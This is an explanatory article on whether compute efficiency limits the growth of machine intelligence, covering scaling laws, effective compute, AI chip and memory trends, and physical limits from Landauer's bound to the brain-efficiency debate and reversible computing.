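# Is the growth of machine intelligence limited by compute efficiency? Hardware trends, software speedups and the limits of proof

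## What compute efficiency is and how it could limit intelligence

In artificial intelligence, compute efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of hardware, electricity or money. It improves when chips do more arithmetic per dollar or per unit of energy, and when programs reach the same result with less arithmetic. If both kinds of improvement stop, better AI has to come from more chips and more power plants, which budgets and electricity grids limit. If software can still become much more efficient, AI could keep improving on existing chips.

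### Counting and pricing computation

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, runs by doing a huge number of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and researchers measure the size of an AI task in FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it does per second, written FLOP/s. Two ratios measure hardware efficiency. Dividing a chip's speed by its price gives FLOP/s per dollar, and dividing its speed by the power it draws gives FLOP per joule, since a watt is one joule per second.

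During training, a program adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers it multiplies by) until the model predicts a large body of text well. A standard approximation is that training requires six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of text. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) also uses this approximation. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

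Suppose the developer rents chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at $2 an hour each. No program reaches the peak, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A program's utilisation is the share of the peak that it uses. *Research POV* (2025), a summary by the AI computing seller Together AI of an essay by its engineer Dan Fu, gives about 20% for recent large training runs. At 20%, 10,000 chips would finish the invented run in 35 days for about $17 million. At 40%, the time and cost would halve. Since utilisation cannot pass 100%, better tuning can cut the time and cost from the 20% level by at most a factor of five.

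Inference is the running of the finished model. It takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the invented model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The model is trained once but runs inference for every answer, and after 30 billion such answers inference has used as many operations as training did. Using more compute for inference can also make a model more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, and reports particularly large gains on harder problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

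Inference speed can mean throughput, the work a system completes per second for all its users together, or latency, how long one user waits for an answer. Raising throughput can increase latency. A server that collects 100 requests and processes them as a batch fetches the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, which raises throughput, but the first user has to wait for the batch to fill. More chips easily raise throughput because they can serve more people in parallel. They reduce latency less, because a model usually writes its answer one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it.

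### Why each gain costs more than the last

Efficiency would matter much less if ability came cheap. Developers measure a model's error in training by its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token, and across many models the loss falls as a power of the compute that went into training. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law:

L = L₀ + K × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and K and a are constants that researchers fit to data. Compute can reduce only the excess above the floor, and cutting that excess by a given percentage requires multiplying compute by the same factor, however good the model already is.

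If the exponent were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, cutting the excess loss by 10% would take 2.9 times the compute. If the current training run costs $100 million, the next one would cost $287 million, the one after that about $820 million, and the tenth from now about $3.8 trillion. But if chips and software together multiply effective compute per dollar by 2.9 every year, the developer can take one such step a year indefinitely, at $100 million each.

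Real exponents can be smaller than the invented one, so that reducing the loss takes more compute. Lu illustrates the argument with 0.063, at which halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times the compute, against about 1,000 times at 0.1. Lu reads the C in the formula as counting only the work that the model's mathematics implies. It leaves out the energy, time and engineering needed to do that work, which depend on efficiency. Lu therefore adds time to the law. If a project starts with one year's worth of compute and then keeps the same yearly physical budget for ten years, Lu's formula gives a 14% fall in excess loss with no gain in efficiency. The fall is 25% if efficiency doubles every two years, and 31% if it doubles every 16 months, an older estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition.

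Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency. This is an interpretation of known laws, without new experiments to support it, and it holds only for a fixed budget. A developer whose budget grows can keep moving down the curve for a while without any gain in efficiency.

It is much less certain how a lower loss translates into intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, leaves open whether exponential growth in compute would bring linear growth in abilities, exponential growth, or something in between. A small drop in loss might make little practical difference, or it might enable a model to do a new kind of task. A scaling law therefore gives the compute needed for the next improvement in prediction, but it does not set a level at which intelligence stops growing.

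### Effective compute

Researchers combine progress from chips, spending and algorithms into a single measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. If a new training method matches an old model's score with a third of the operations, adopting it triples effective compute, just as tripling the number of chips would.

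Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors. Better chips give 1.5 times as much compute per dollar. Investment in hardware grows 2.5 times. Better algorithms cut the compute for a fixed result to a third, which counts as a factor of 3. The product is

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

or about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10 as a cautious figure.

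Only the 1.5 from chips and the 3 from algorithms are gains in efficiency. The 2.5 is growth in spending, because a company that buys two and a half times as many chips has more compute but the same efficiency. Without growth in spending, effective compute would rise by a factor of 4.5 a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of just under three. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply 45% of the total growth, spending 38% and chips 17%.

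Spending accounts for an even larger share of growth when only the physical compute in the largest training runs is counted. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the dashboard also reports.

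Compute efficiency matters because spending is the factor most likely to slow. The essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that investment in computing power and algorithmic research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Most further progress would then have to come from efficiency, which could contribute a good deal if the trend of the last decade continues. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation applies to today's abilities, and they add that more advanced systems might need much more compute, which would offset part of the saving.

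The figure of 11 is uncertain because it is the product of three uncertain factors, whose errors multiply. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the product to 22.5. Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, although some software savings grow with the size of the training run and so depend on the spending.

### The dispute over the limit

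Whether compute efficiency limits machine intelligence depends on three things: how close chips are to the most arithmetic anyone can get from a dollar or a joule, how close software is to the fewest operations the job requires, and how much hardware the search for better software needs, since researchers have to test their ideas by running them. Chips might be near their limit while software still has plenty of room to improve. Further progress would then depend on whether researchers can find the software savings without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly speed up on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems can do all of AI research.

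Tim Dettmers, a researcher who made his name with methods for running models at low numerical precision, takes the compute-limited view. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts from the fact that a chip has to move data as well as calculate. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheap faster than they make memory cheap, so a designer can easily add arithmetic circuits that the memory is then unable to feed. In his account GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that a designer can add only once, such as number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He combines this with the diminishing returns of scaling. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, and for years exponentially improving GPUs cancelled that out, so costs rose only gently. Without the improvement the costs themselves become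 exponential, and in December 2025 he gave scaling one or two more years. He sees little relief in software either, because he considers the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, close to physically optimal. The essay offers no measurements for the 2018 peak, and Epoch AI's 49% a year since 2023 is hard to square with it, unless much of that gain comes from the very number formats that he counts as one-offs. (Dettmers has since written that an AI model produced more than 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictation.)

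By contrast, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that software could become about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times, more efficient. They assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and they projected that training a model two generations after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would take 10²⁹. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. They argue that the brain is also far from the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution searched blindly and under biological constraints. They add another 4 to 12 orders for this, for a total of 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle.

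Davidson and colleagues call their text a rough research note, and the part of their estimate that goes beyond the brain is the weakest. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes the same kind of estimate, and its author says in a comment that the figures came from asking various people to guess and are "especially speculative". The conclusion could hold even if the guess is badly wrong, since three orders of magnitude instead of 13 would still let software multiply effective compute by a thousand. Dettmers's case for the transformer does not fully answer the argument, because he is mostly concerned with how well a network design suits the physics of a chip. Davidson and colleagues count every way of learning more from each operation, including better training data, and a design that suits its chip perfectly could still learn slowly.

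## How fast chips are improving, and where the gains come from

A chip calculates with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and for decades chips improved mainly because manufacturers made the switches smaller. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady pace. This observation became Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the doubling time at 2.9 years for AI chips from 2010 to 2023.

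### Why clock speeds stalled

A chip with twice as many transistors would use twice the power if nothing else changed. But smaller transistors also need less energy, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out how much less. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains their rule, which engineers call Dennard scaling. If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each one switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switch depends on the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt), which also falls by 1.4, and on the square of the voltage. Altogether it falls by 1.4³. The power that a square millimetre of chip uses is the number of transistors, times their speed, times the energy per switch:

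1.4² × 1.4 × 1/1.4³ = 1

Each generation of chips could therefore do about 2.7 times as much switching with the same power.

The rule stopped working in the early 2000s because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor in its off state holds back the current with an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over it. At room temperature this leakage grows almost threefold for every 26 millivolts by which a designer lowers the barrier, so a cut of 100 millivolts would multiply it by nearly 50. A lower supply voltage needs a lower barrier, because the transistor would otherwise switch too slowly. By about 2005 voltages had almost stopped falling. At a constant voltage the energy per switch falls by only 1.4 in each generation, and the calculation becomes

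1.4² × 1.4 × 1/1.4 = 2

At full speed, every new generation would have used twice as much power per square millimetre as the last.

Designers had also been raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, faster than transistors sped up, by cutting the work into shorter steps. At the end of the 1980s a step lasted 60 to 90 times as long as a basic circuit takes to respond, and by 2003–2004 only 12 to 25 times as long. This used a lot of energy. The National Research Council compared two Intel processors, the i486 and the later Pentium 4, as if both used the same transistors, and found that the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times the power. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip, so clock speeds levelled off.

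Moore's law continued, and designers had to find another use for the extra transistors. Doubling the transistors in a single processor made it only about 50% faster. Two processors side by side can do twice the work, but only if the program can divide its work between them, and many programs can't. A neural network's work can be divided because it is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and a chip can calculate every entry of the result separately. Epoch AI's 2023 study found no significant change in the clock speed of AI chips since 2010, while their speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years.

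### Where the gains of AI chips come from

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference keynote, traces the peak inference speed of a single chip from about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100, a thousandfold gain in about ten years. A later version of the chart, in slides on the website of the National Academies, adds Nvidia's B200 at 20,000 trillion. The two versions divide the gain like this:

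| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× | Only down to one bit |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Hardly |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× | Only if models can do without more of their numbers |
| Larger die | none | 2× | Yes, with more silicon |

The factors multiply to 1,000 and 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reports that Nvidia's Bill Dally contrasted the thousandfold gain with the 2.5 times from smaller transistors. He probably overstated the contrast, because designers built the matrix units from extra transistors, and the number of transistors on a chip grows about elevenfold in ten years at Epoch AI's rate.

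A number format fixes how many bits a chip uses for each number. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but neural networks tolerate such low precision well, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from November 2026, gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Going from 4 bits to 1 would take two more halvings, which by this rule would make chips about four times as fast, if models still worked with such numbers.

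Matrix instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. A chip has to fetch and decode each instruction before executing it. According to a 2021 talk at the MLSys conference, this takes roughly 25 to 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), almost regardless of what the instruction does. A single multiply-and-add on 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. The arithmetic in a matrix instruction takes 110 to 160 picojoules, so the overhead falls to between 22% and 16% of that. Eliminating the 16% overhead would save only about a seventh of the total energy.

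The chip can double its speed by skipping zeros only if half of the model's numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, so the peak figure is too high for any other model.

The B200 gets its larger area by joining two dies in one package. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and chipmaking machines cannot print one larger than 858 square millimetres. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, also joins two dies of the maximum size and has 336 billion transistors, according to Jon Peddie Research. Designers could join more, but each extra die adds silicon and power use as well as speed, so it does little for speed per dollar or per joule. In the National Academies slides, energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the 12 years in which speed rose 5,000-fold. The newest chip must therefore draw about four times as much power as the one from 2012.

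### The memory wall

Faster arithmetic helps only if the data arrives in time, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware grew by a factor of 60,000, while memory bandwidth (the data that memory can deliver per second) grew by a factor of 100 and the bandwidth of the links between chips by a factor of 30. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, and it is the long-run evidence behind Dettmers's argument that designers can easily add more arithmetic than memory can supply with data. Moving data also takes energy. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accessing DRAM, the main memory outside the processor die, takes about 100 times as much energy as accessing memory on the die.

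The gap matters most when a model writes text. If each parameter occupies one byte (8 bits), the invented model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes. For every token, the chip has to read all of it and do two operations per parameter. Rubin's memory delivers up to 22 terabytes a second, so the reading takes 4.5 milliseconds. Nvidia's specifications for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips work out at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second per chip. At that speed the arithmetic takes about 0.01 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

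The chip can use that time to serve other users in the same batch. With 100 users, the arithmetic still takes only about 1.1 milliseconds, so the chip produces 100 tokens in roughly the time it takes to produce one. But each user still gets at most 220 tokens per second, and adding another chip with its own copy of the model would not raise that limit. Batches cannot grow indefinitely, because the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for each user's text, and this cache can become as large as the model itself.

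To reduce latency, a developer can split the model over eight chips, so that each reads an eighth of the parameters in about 0.6 milliseconds. But the chips have to exchange results many times for every token, and each exchange has a delay that extra chips do not shorten. According to *InferenceX Articles*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but memory latency, the delay before data arrives, does not improve. Together, these two delays account for most of the time per token once that time falls below about a millisecond, although better code can overlap some of this waiting with useful work.

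Recent chips have narrowed the gap between arithmetic and memory speed for 16-bit numbers, but widened it for the narrower formats that designers have favoured. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the H100 could do about 300 16-bit operations for every byte its memory delivered, and the figure for Rubin is about 180. For 8-bit numbers, the ratio rose from 600 to 800. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The agentic figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, so a count of operations alone understates recent progress for this kind of work.

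Manufacturers can keep improving memory bandwidth by widening the connection to the processor and by packing more memory beside it, but this is expensive. High-bandwidth memory already costs more than any other component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the world's production of it in 2025.

### Current rates of improvement

The rise of 49% a year in performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, gives 2.3 times as much performance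 per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and it accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. The 49% average therefore covers barely one change of generation, and the next change may bring a larger or smaller improvement.

Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the chip's price, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's profit margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would rise even if the chips didn't improve.

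Performance in this series means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gets the same score as before, so most of the gain from narrower formats drops out. On this measure, the GB300 gives about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 of 2020, which already had matrix units and 16-bit formats. This is evidence against Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that only one-off features have improved it since. Some of the gain from narrower formats remains in the scores, though. Rubin does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers, more than four times as many, so it scores more than twice as high in the 8-bit format.

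Epoch AI's older price series showed slower improvement. In the 2023 study, performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips (about 39% a year), and the November 2026 overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years across generations (32% a year). The 2023 study counted only 32-bit operations, so it missed the matrix units and narrow number formats that people buy AI chips for. The H100 is about 30 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The study also fitted its trend to individual chip models, regardless of sales, and covered 13 years instead of three. Improvement may not have accelerated at all, since the uncertainty range of the 2023 estimate, 27% to 54% a year, overlaps with the new one.

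Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the operations per joule of leading chips double about every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview still gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies 29%. It also says the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which works out to about 32% more each year. The current rate could well be nearer 30% than 40%.

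At fixed precision, chips are improving more slowly than the headlines suggest. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also by Rahman (2024), found that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year. From the H100 of 2022 to Rubin in 2026 it grew about 42% a year, but Rubin has two dies and the H100 has one, so the growth per die was only about 19% a year. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported a fivefold gain over Blackwell in a single generation, from 10 × 10¹⁵ to 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers. According to Jon Peddie Research, the Rubin figure includes the gain from skipping zeros. The National Academies slides, which also count that gain, give the Blackwell B200 20 × 10¹⁵, so the like-for-like gain would be closer to 2.5 times.

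### Better chips and more chips

Better chips account for less than half of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, spending must supply the rest:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

This division mixes two periods, but Epoch AI's sales table gives a similar result. Quarterly spending rose from $15.5 billion at the end of 2023 to $60.1 billion at the end of 2025, roughly doubling each year, while performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. By either calculation, spending supplied a little under three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending stayed constant and chips kept improving at 49% a year, the compute sold per quarter would take almost six years to grow tenfold,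 instead of two and a half.

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth is already slowing further, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown might only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

More spending also means more electricity. Performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at about the same pace, so a dollar's worth of new chips draws about as much power as a dollar's worth of old ones. If spending on chips grows 1.7 times a year, so does the power needed by each year's new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres already had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Where the grid has no power to spare, buying more of the same chips does not help, and more compute has to come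 from more operations per joule, which physics limits.

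## How far physics lets chips improve

### The energy of erasing a bit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation. Before a chip erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0, so the number of states the chip might be in has halved. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the number of possible states of the chip and its surroundings fall, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by taking in heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much:

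kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature in kelvin (300 is room temperature), and the ln 2 comes from the halving.

A conventional chip can't store a bit with as little energy as Landauer's minimum, because random heat would flip the bit half the time. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, they switch 4.6 × 10²⁶ times a year in total. To limit errors to one a year, the barrier has to be about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This is almost 90 times Landauer's minimum, and conventional logic turns nearly all of it into heat at every switch.

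### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule a chip could reach if designers optimised it only for energy. CMOS is the transistor technology used in almost all processors today. The estimate is for operations on 4-bit numbers, and it includes the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires, as well as the energy lost to leakage.

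The energy that transistors use per operation is the energy of one switch times the number of switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. If only a tenth of them switch, an operation takes 30 switches. A real chip also needs control logic, which could raise the number of transistors tenfold, so the upper estimate is 3,000 switches if all of them switch.

Wires have capacitance too, so the chip also uses energy to charge and drain them. Each switch needs at least one wire, so the energy per operation is

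capacitance per metre × length of a wire × number of wires × voltage²

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's minimum, raised for reliability |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 | 3,000 | The 4-bit multiplier, without and with control logic |
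| Wire capacitance per metre | 20 pF | 200 pF | A tenth of today's value, and today's value |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | The smallest conceivable transistors, and the industry's plans for 2037 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | The lowest that seems practical, and the industry's plans |

At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because high energy use in either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total high. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

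The model leaves out leakage because it is negligible in newer transistors. If the H100's transistors leaked as much as an older type did, they would waste 520 watts, most of the 700 the chip draws. Designers have since adopted fin-shaped transistors, for which the same calculation gives 0.01 watts.

The model covers the wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not main memory. According to the same paper, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, while a whole 16-bit operation takes only about 0.15. The ceiling is therefore too high for work such as generating text, in which the chip keeps reading the language model's parameters from memory.

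According to its datasheet, the H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. To compare this with the ceiling, Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The 16-bit ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Under the same assumption, the headroom for 8-bit numbers is about 400 times, because halving the bits quadruples the ceiling but only doubles the H100's speed.

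### Ten times or two hundred

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate that conventional chips are only about a factor of ten from their limit. They looked at the energy of a single logic signal, which is projected to halve to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030 in the chip industry's roadmap. They think it could then fall by perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise causes trouble, for a total reduction of about eightfold.

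This leaves out any savings from using fewer signals per operation, which used to be as important as better devices. Frank and Edwards compare the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022. The later one is about 41,600 times as energy-efficient, and they attribute a factor of 200 to better devices and 208 to better architecture.

The two estimates also disagree about the devices. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a switch and its wire together use 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Frank and Edwards's noise limit is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 140 times as much. Frank and Edwards start from existing circuits, in which stray capacitance and the need to drive several other gates multiply the energy of the bare transistor by 30 to 40. Ho and colleagues let transistors and wires shrink much further than the industry plans. Under the industry's roadmap, the spacing of transistor gates falls only from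 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which is the worst case in Ho and colleagues' model. For the next decade, Frank and Edwards's figure is probably the better guide to devices, because the factor of 200 would need transistors that no manufacturer has scheduled.

If efficiency improves at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a ceiling is

years = ln(headroom) / ln(1 + annual gain)

| Headroom | At 30% a year | At 40% a year |
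|---|---|---|
| 10× (Frank and Edwards) | 9 years | 7 years |
| 50× (Ho and colleagues, low) | 15 years | 12 years |
| 207× (Ho and colleagues, central) | 20 years | 16 years |
| 1,000× (Ho and colleagues, high) | 26 years | 21 years |

The range of 50 to 1,000 comes from the summary that Ho and colleagues published with the paper. Under their central estimate, efficiency could keep improving from the H100's release in 2022 until about 2040. Chips would reach the Sandia limit in the early 2030s, or somewhat later if architecture keeps improving too. Progress would probably slow well before either date, because the last savings are usually the hardest to get.

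Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the ceiling could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations on a year of the world's entire energy consumption, roughly ten billion times the number used to train GPT-4. Electricity is still a small part of the price of computation. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. If the hardware became free, computation would get 11 times cheaper. After that, its price could fall only if each operation used less energy or electricity got cheaper.

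### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is a natural benchmark for how efficient physics allows computers to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics permits. If he is right, hardware could still improve about a millionfold after matching the brain. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues instead that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit. In that case, hardware that matched the brain could improve at most about tenfold, too little to quickly produce far more capable minds.

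Cannell estimates that a reliable bit takes up to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. He treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile uses that much energy to pass the bit on. A millimetre of wire contains a million tiles, so sending a bit along it takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) at 1 volt, or 10 at a tenth of a volt. By this estimate, all the brain's wiring uses between 0.1 and 1 watt. He gets a similar figure for the synapses, the connections between neurons, by assuming that each does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication with about 100,000 charged particles.

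The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a circuit can in principle recover that energy and lose only kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. A digital 8-bit multiplication could then take about a twenty-thousandth of the energy that Cannell allows for an analog one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy, so moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each bit. Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that a synapse uses some 10,000 molecules to transmit one spike, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect efficiency. Cannell's defence is that a synapse does much more than send one bit, because it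 also stores and updates a connection's strength.

Their disagreement about wires is easier to test, because electrical engineers know how much energy a wire uses. At 200 picofarads per metre, a millimetre of wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Each time the signal changes, half the capacitance times the voltage squared is lost as heat. At 1 volt that is 100 femtojoules, which is Cannell's figure, but at a tenth of a volt it is 1 femtojoule, whereas he predicts 10 femtojoules. His model agrees with today's chips because they run at close to 1 volt, so the agreement is weak evidence that the tiles describe a law of nature.

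Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains that the wires in chips run at a much higher voltage than they need because they share the transistors' voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts for its signal to stand out from the noise. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use roughly half a million times more energy than they have to. To avoid this, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or find a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes thinks both are physically possible, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

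Ordinary cables are also evidence against a universal minimum energy for moving a bit one nanometre. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data through 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That works out at 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics, even though the signal uses 2.5 volts. A thick cable is very different from a wire on a chip, so this doesn't show that chips could do the same.

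Cannell is therefore wrong about the physical law but roughly right about existing technology. Physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. By Frank and Edwards's estimate, the brain still compares well with conventional chips. If 20 watts power 700 trillion synapse firings a second, each firing uses about 29 femtojoules. The H100 uses about 350 for an 8-bit operation when it can't skip zeros. A tenfold improvement would bring chips roughly level with the brain, while chips at Ho and colleagues' ceiling would be more than 30 times as efficient as the brain. Both comparisons assume that a synapse firing is worth one 8-bit operation, which nobody has established.

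The brain's energy efficiency matters less for machine intelligence than the long argument about it suggests. Byrnes pointed out in the prize discussion that an AI with a person's abilities could use a thousand times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20 kilowatts it used would cost $2 an hour. Energy would still limit how many such systems could run at once. Cannell calculated that 5 terawatts, more than the world's current output by his figure, would support 250 million of them.

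### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer erases information, so a computer that never erased any could avoid it. Engineers can approach this with ordinary transistors by charging the wires slowly. If a circuit charges a capacitance C to a voltage V over a time t, the current is CV/t. The heat it produces in a resistance R is the current squared, times R, times t:

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

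Taking ten times as long to charge or drain a wire cuts the energy lost to a tenth, until leakage becomes the larger loss. The circuit can then return most of the energy to the power supply for reuse. But it can drain a wire slowly in this way only if it still has the information to determine what the wire held. It therefore has to keep its intermediate results and later undo the steps that produced them, which takes extra circuitry and time.

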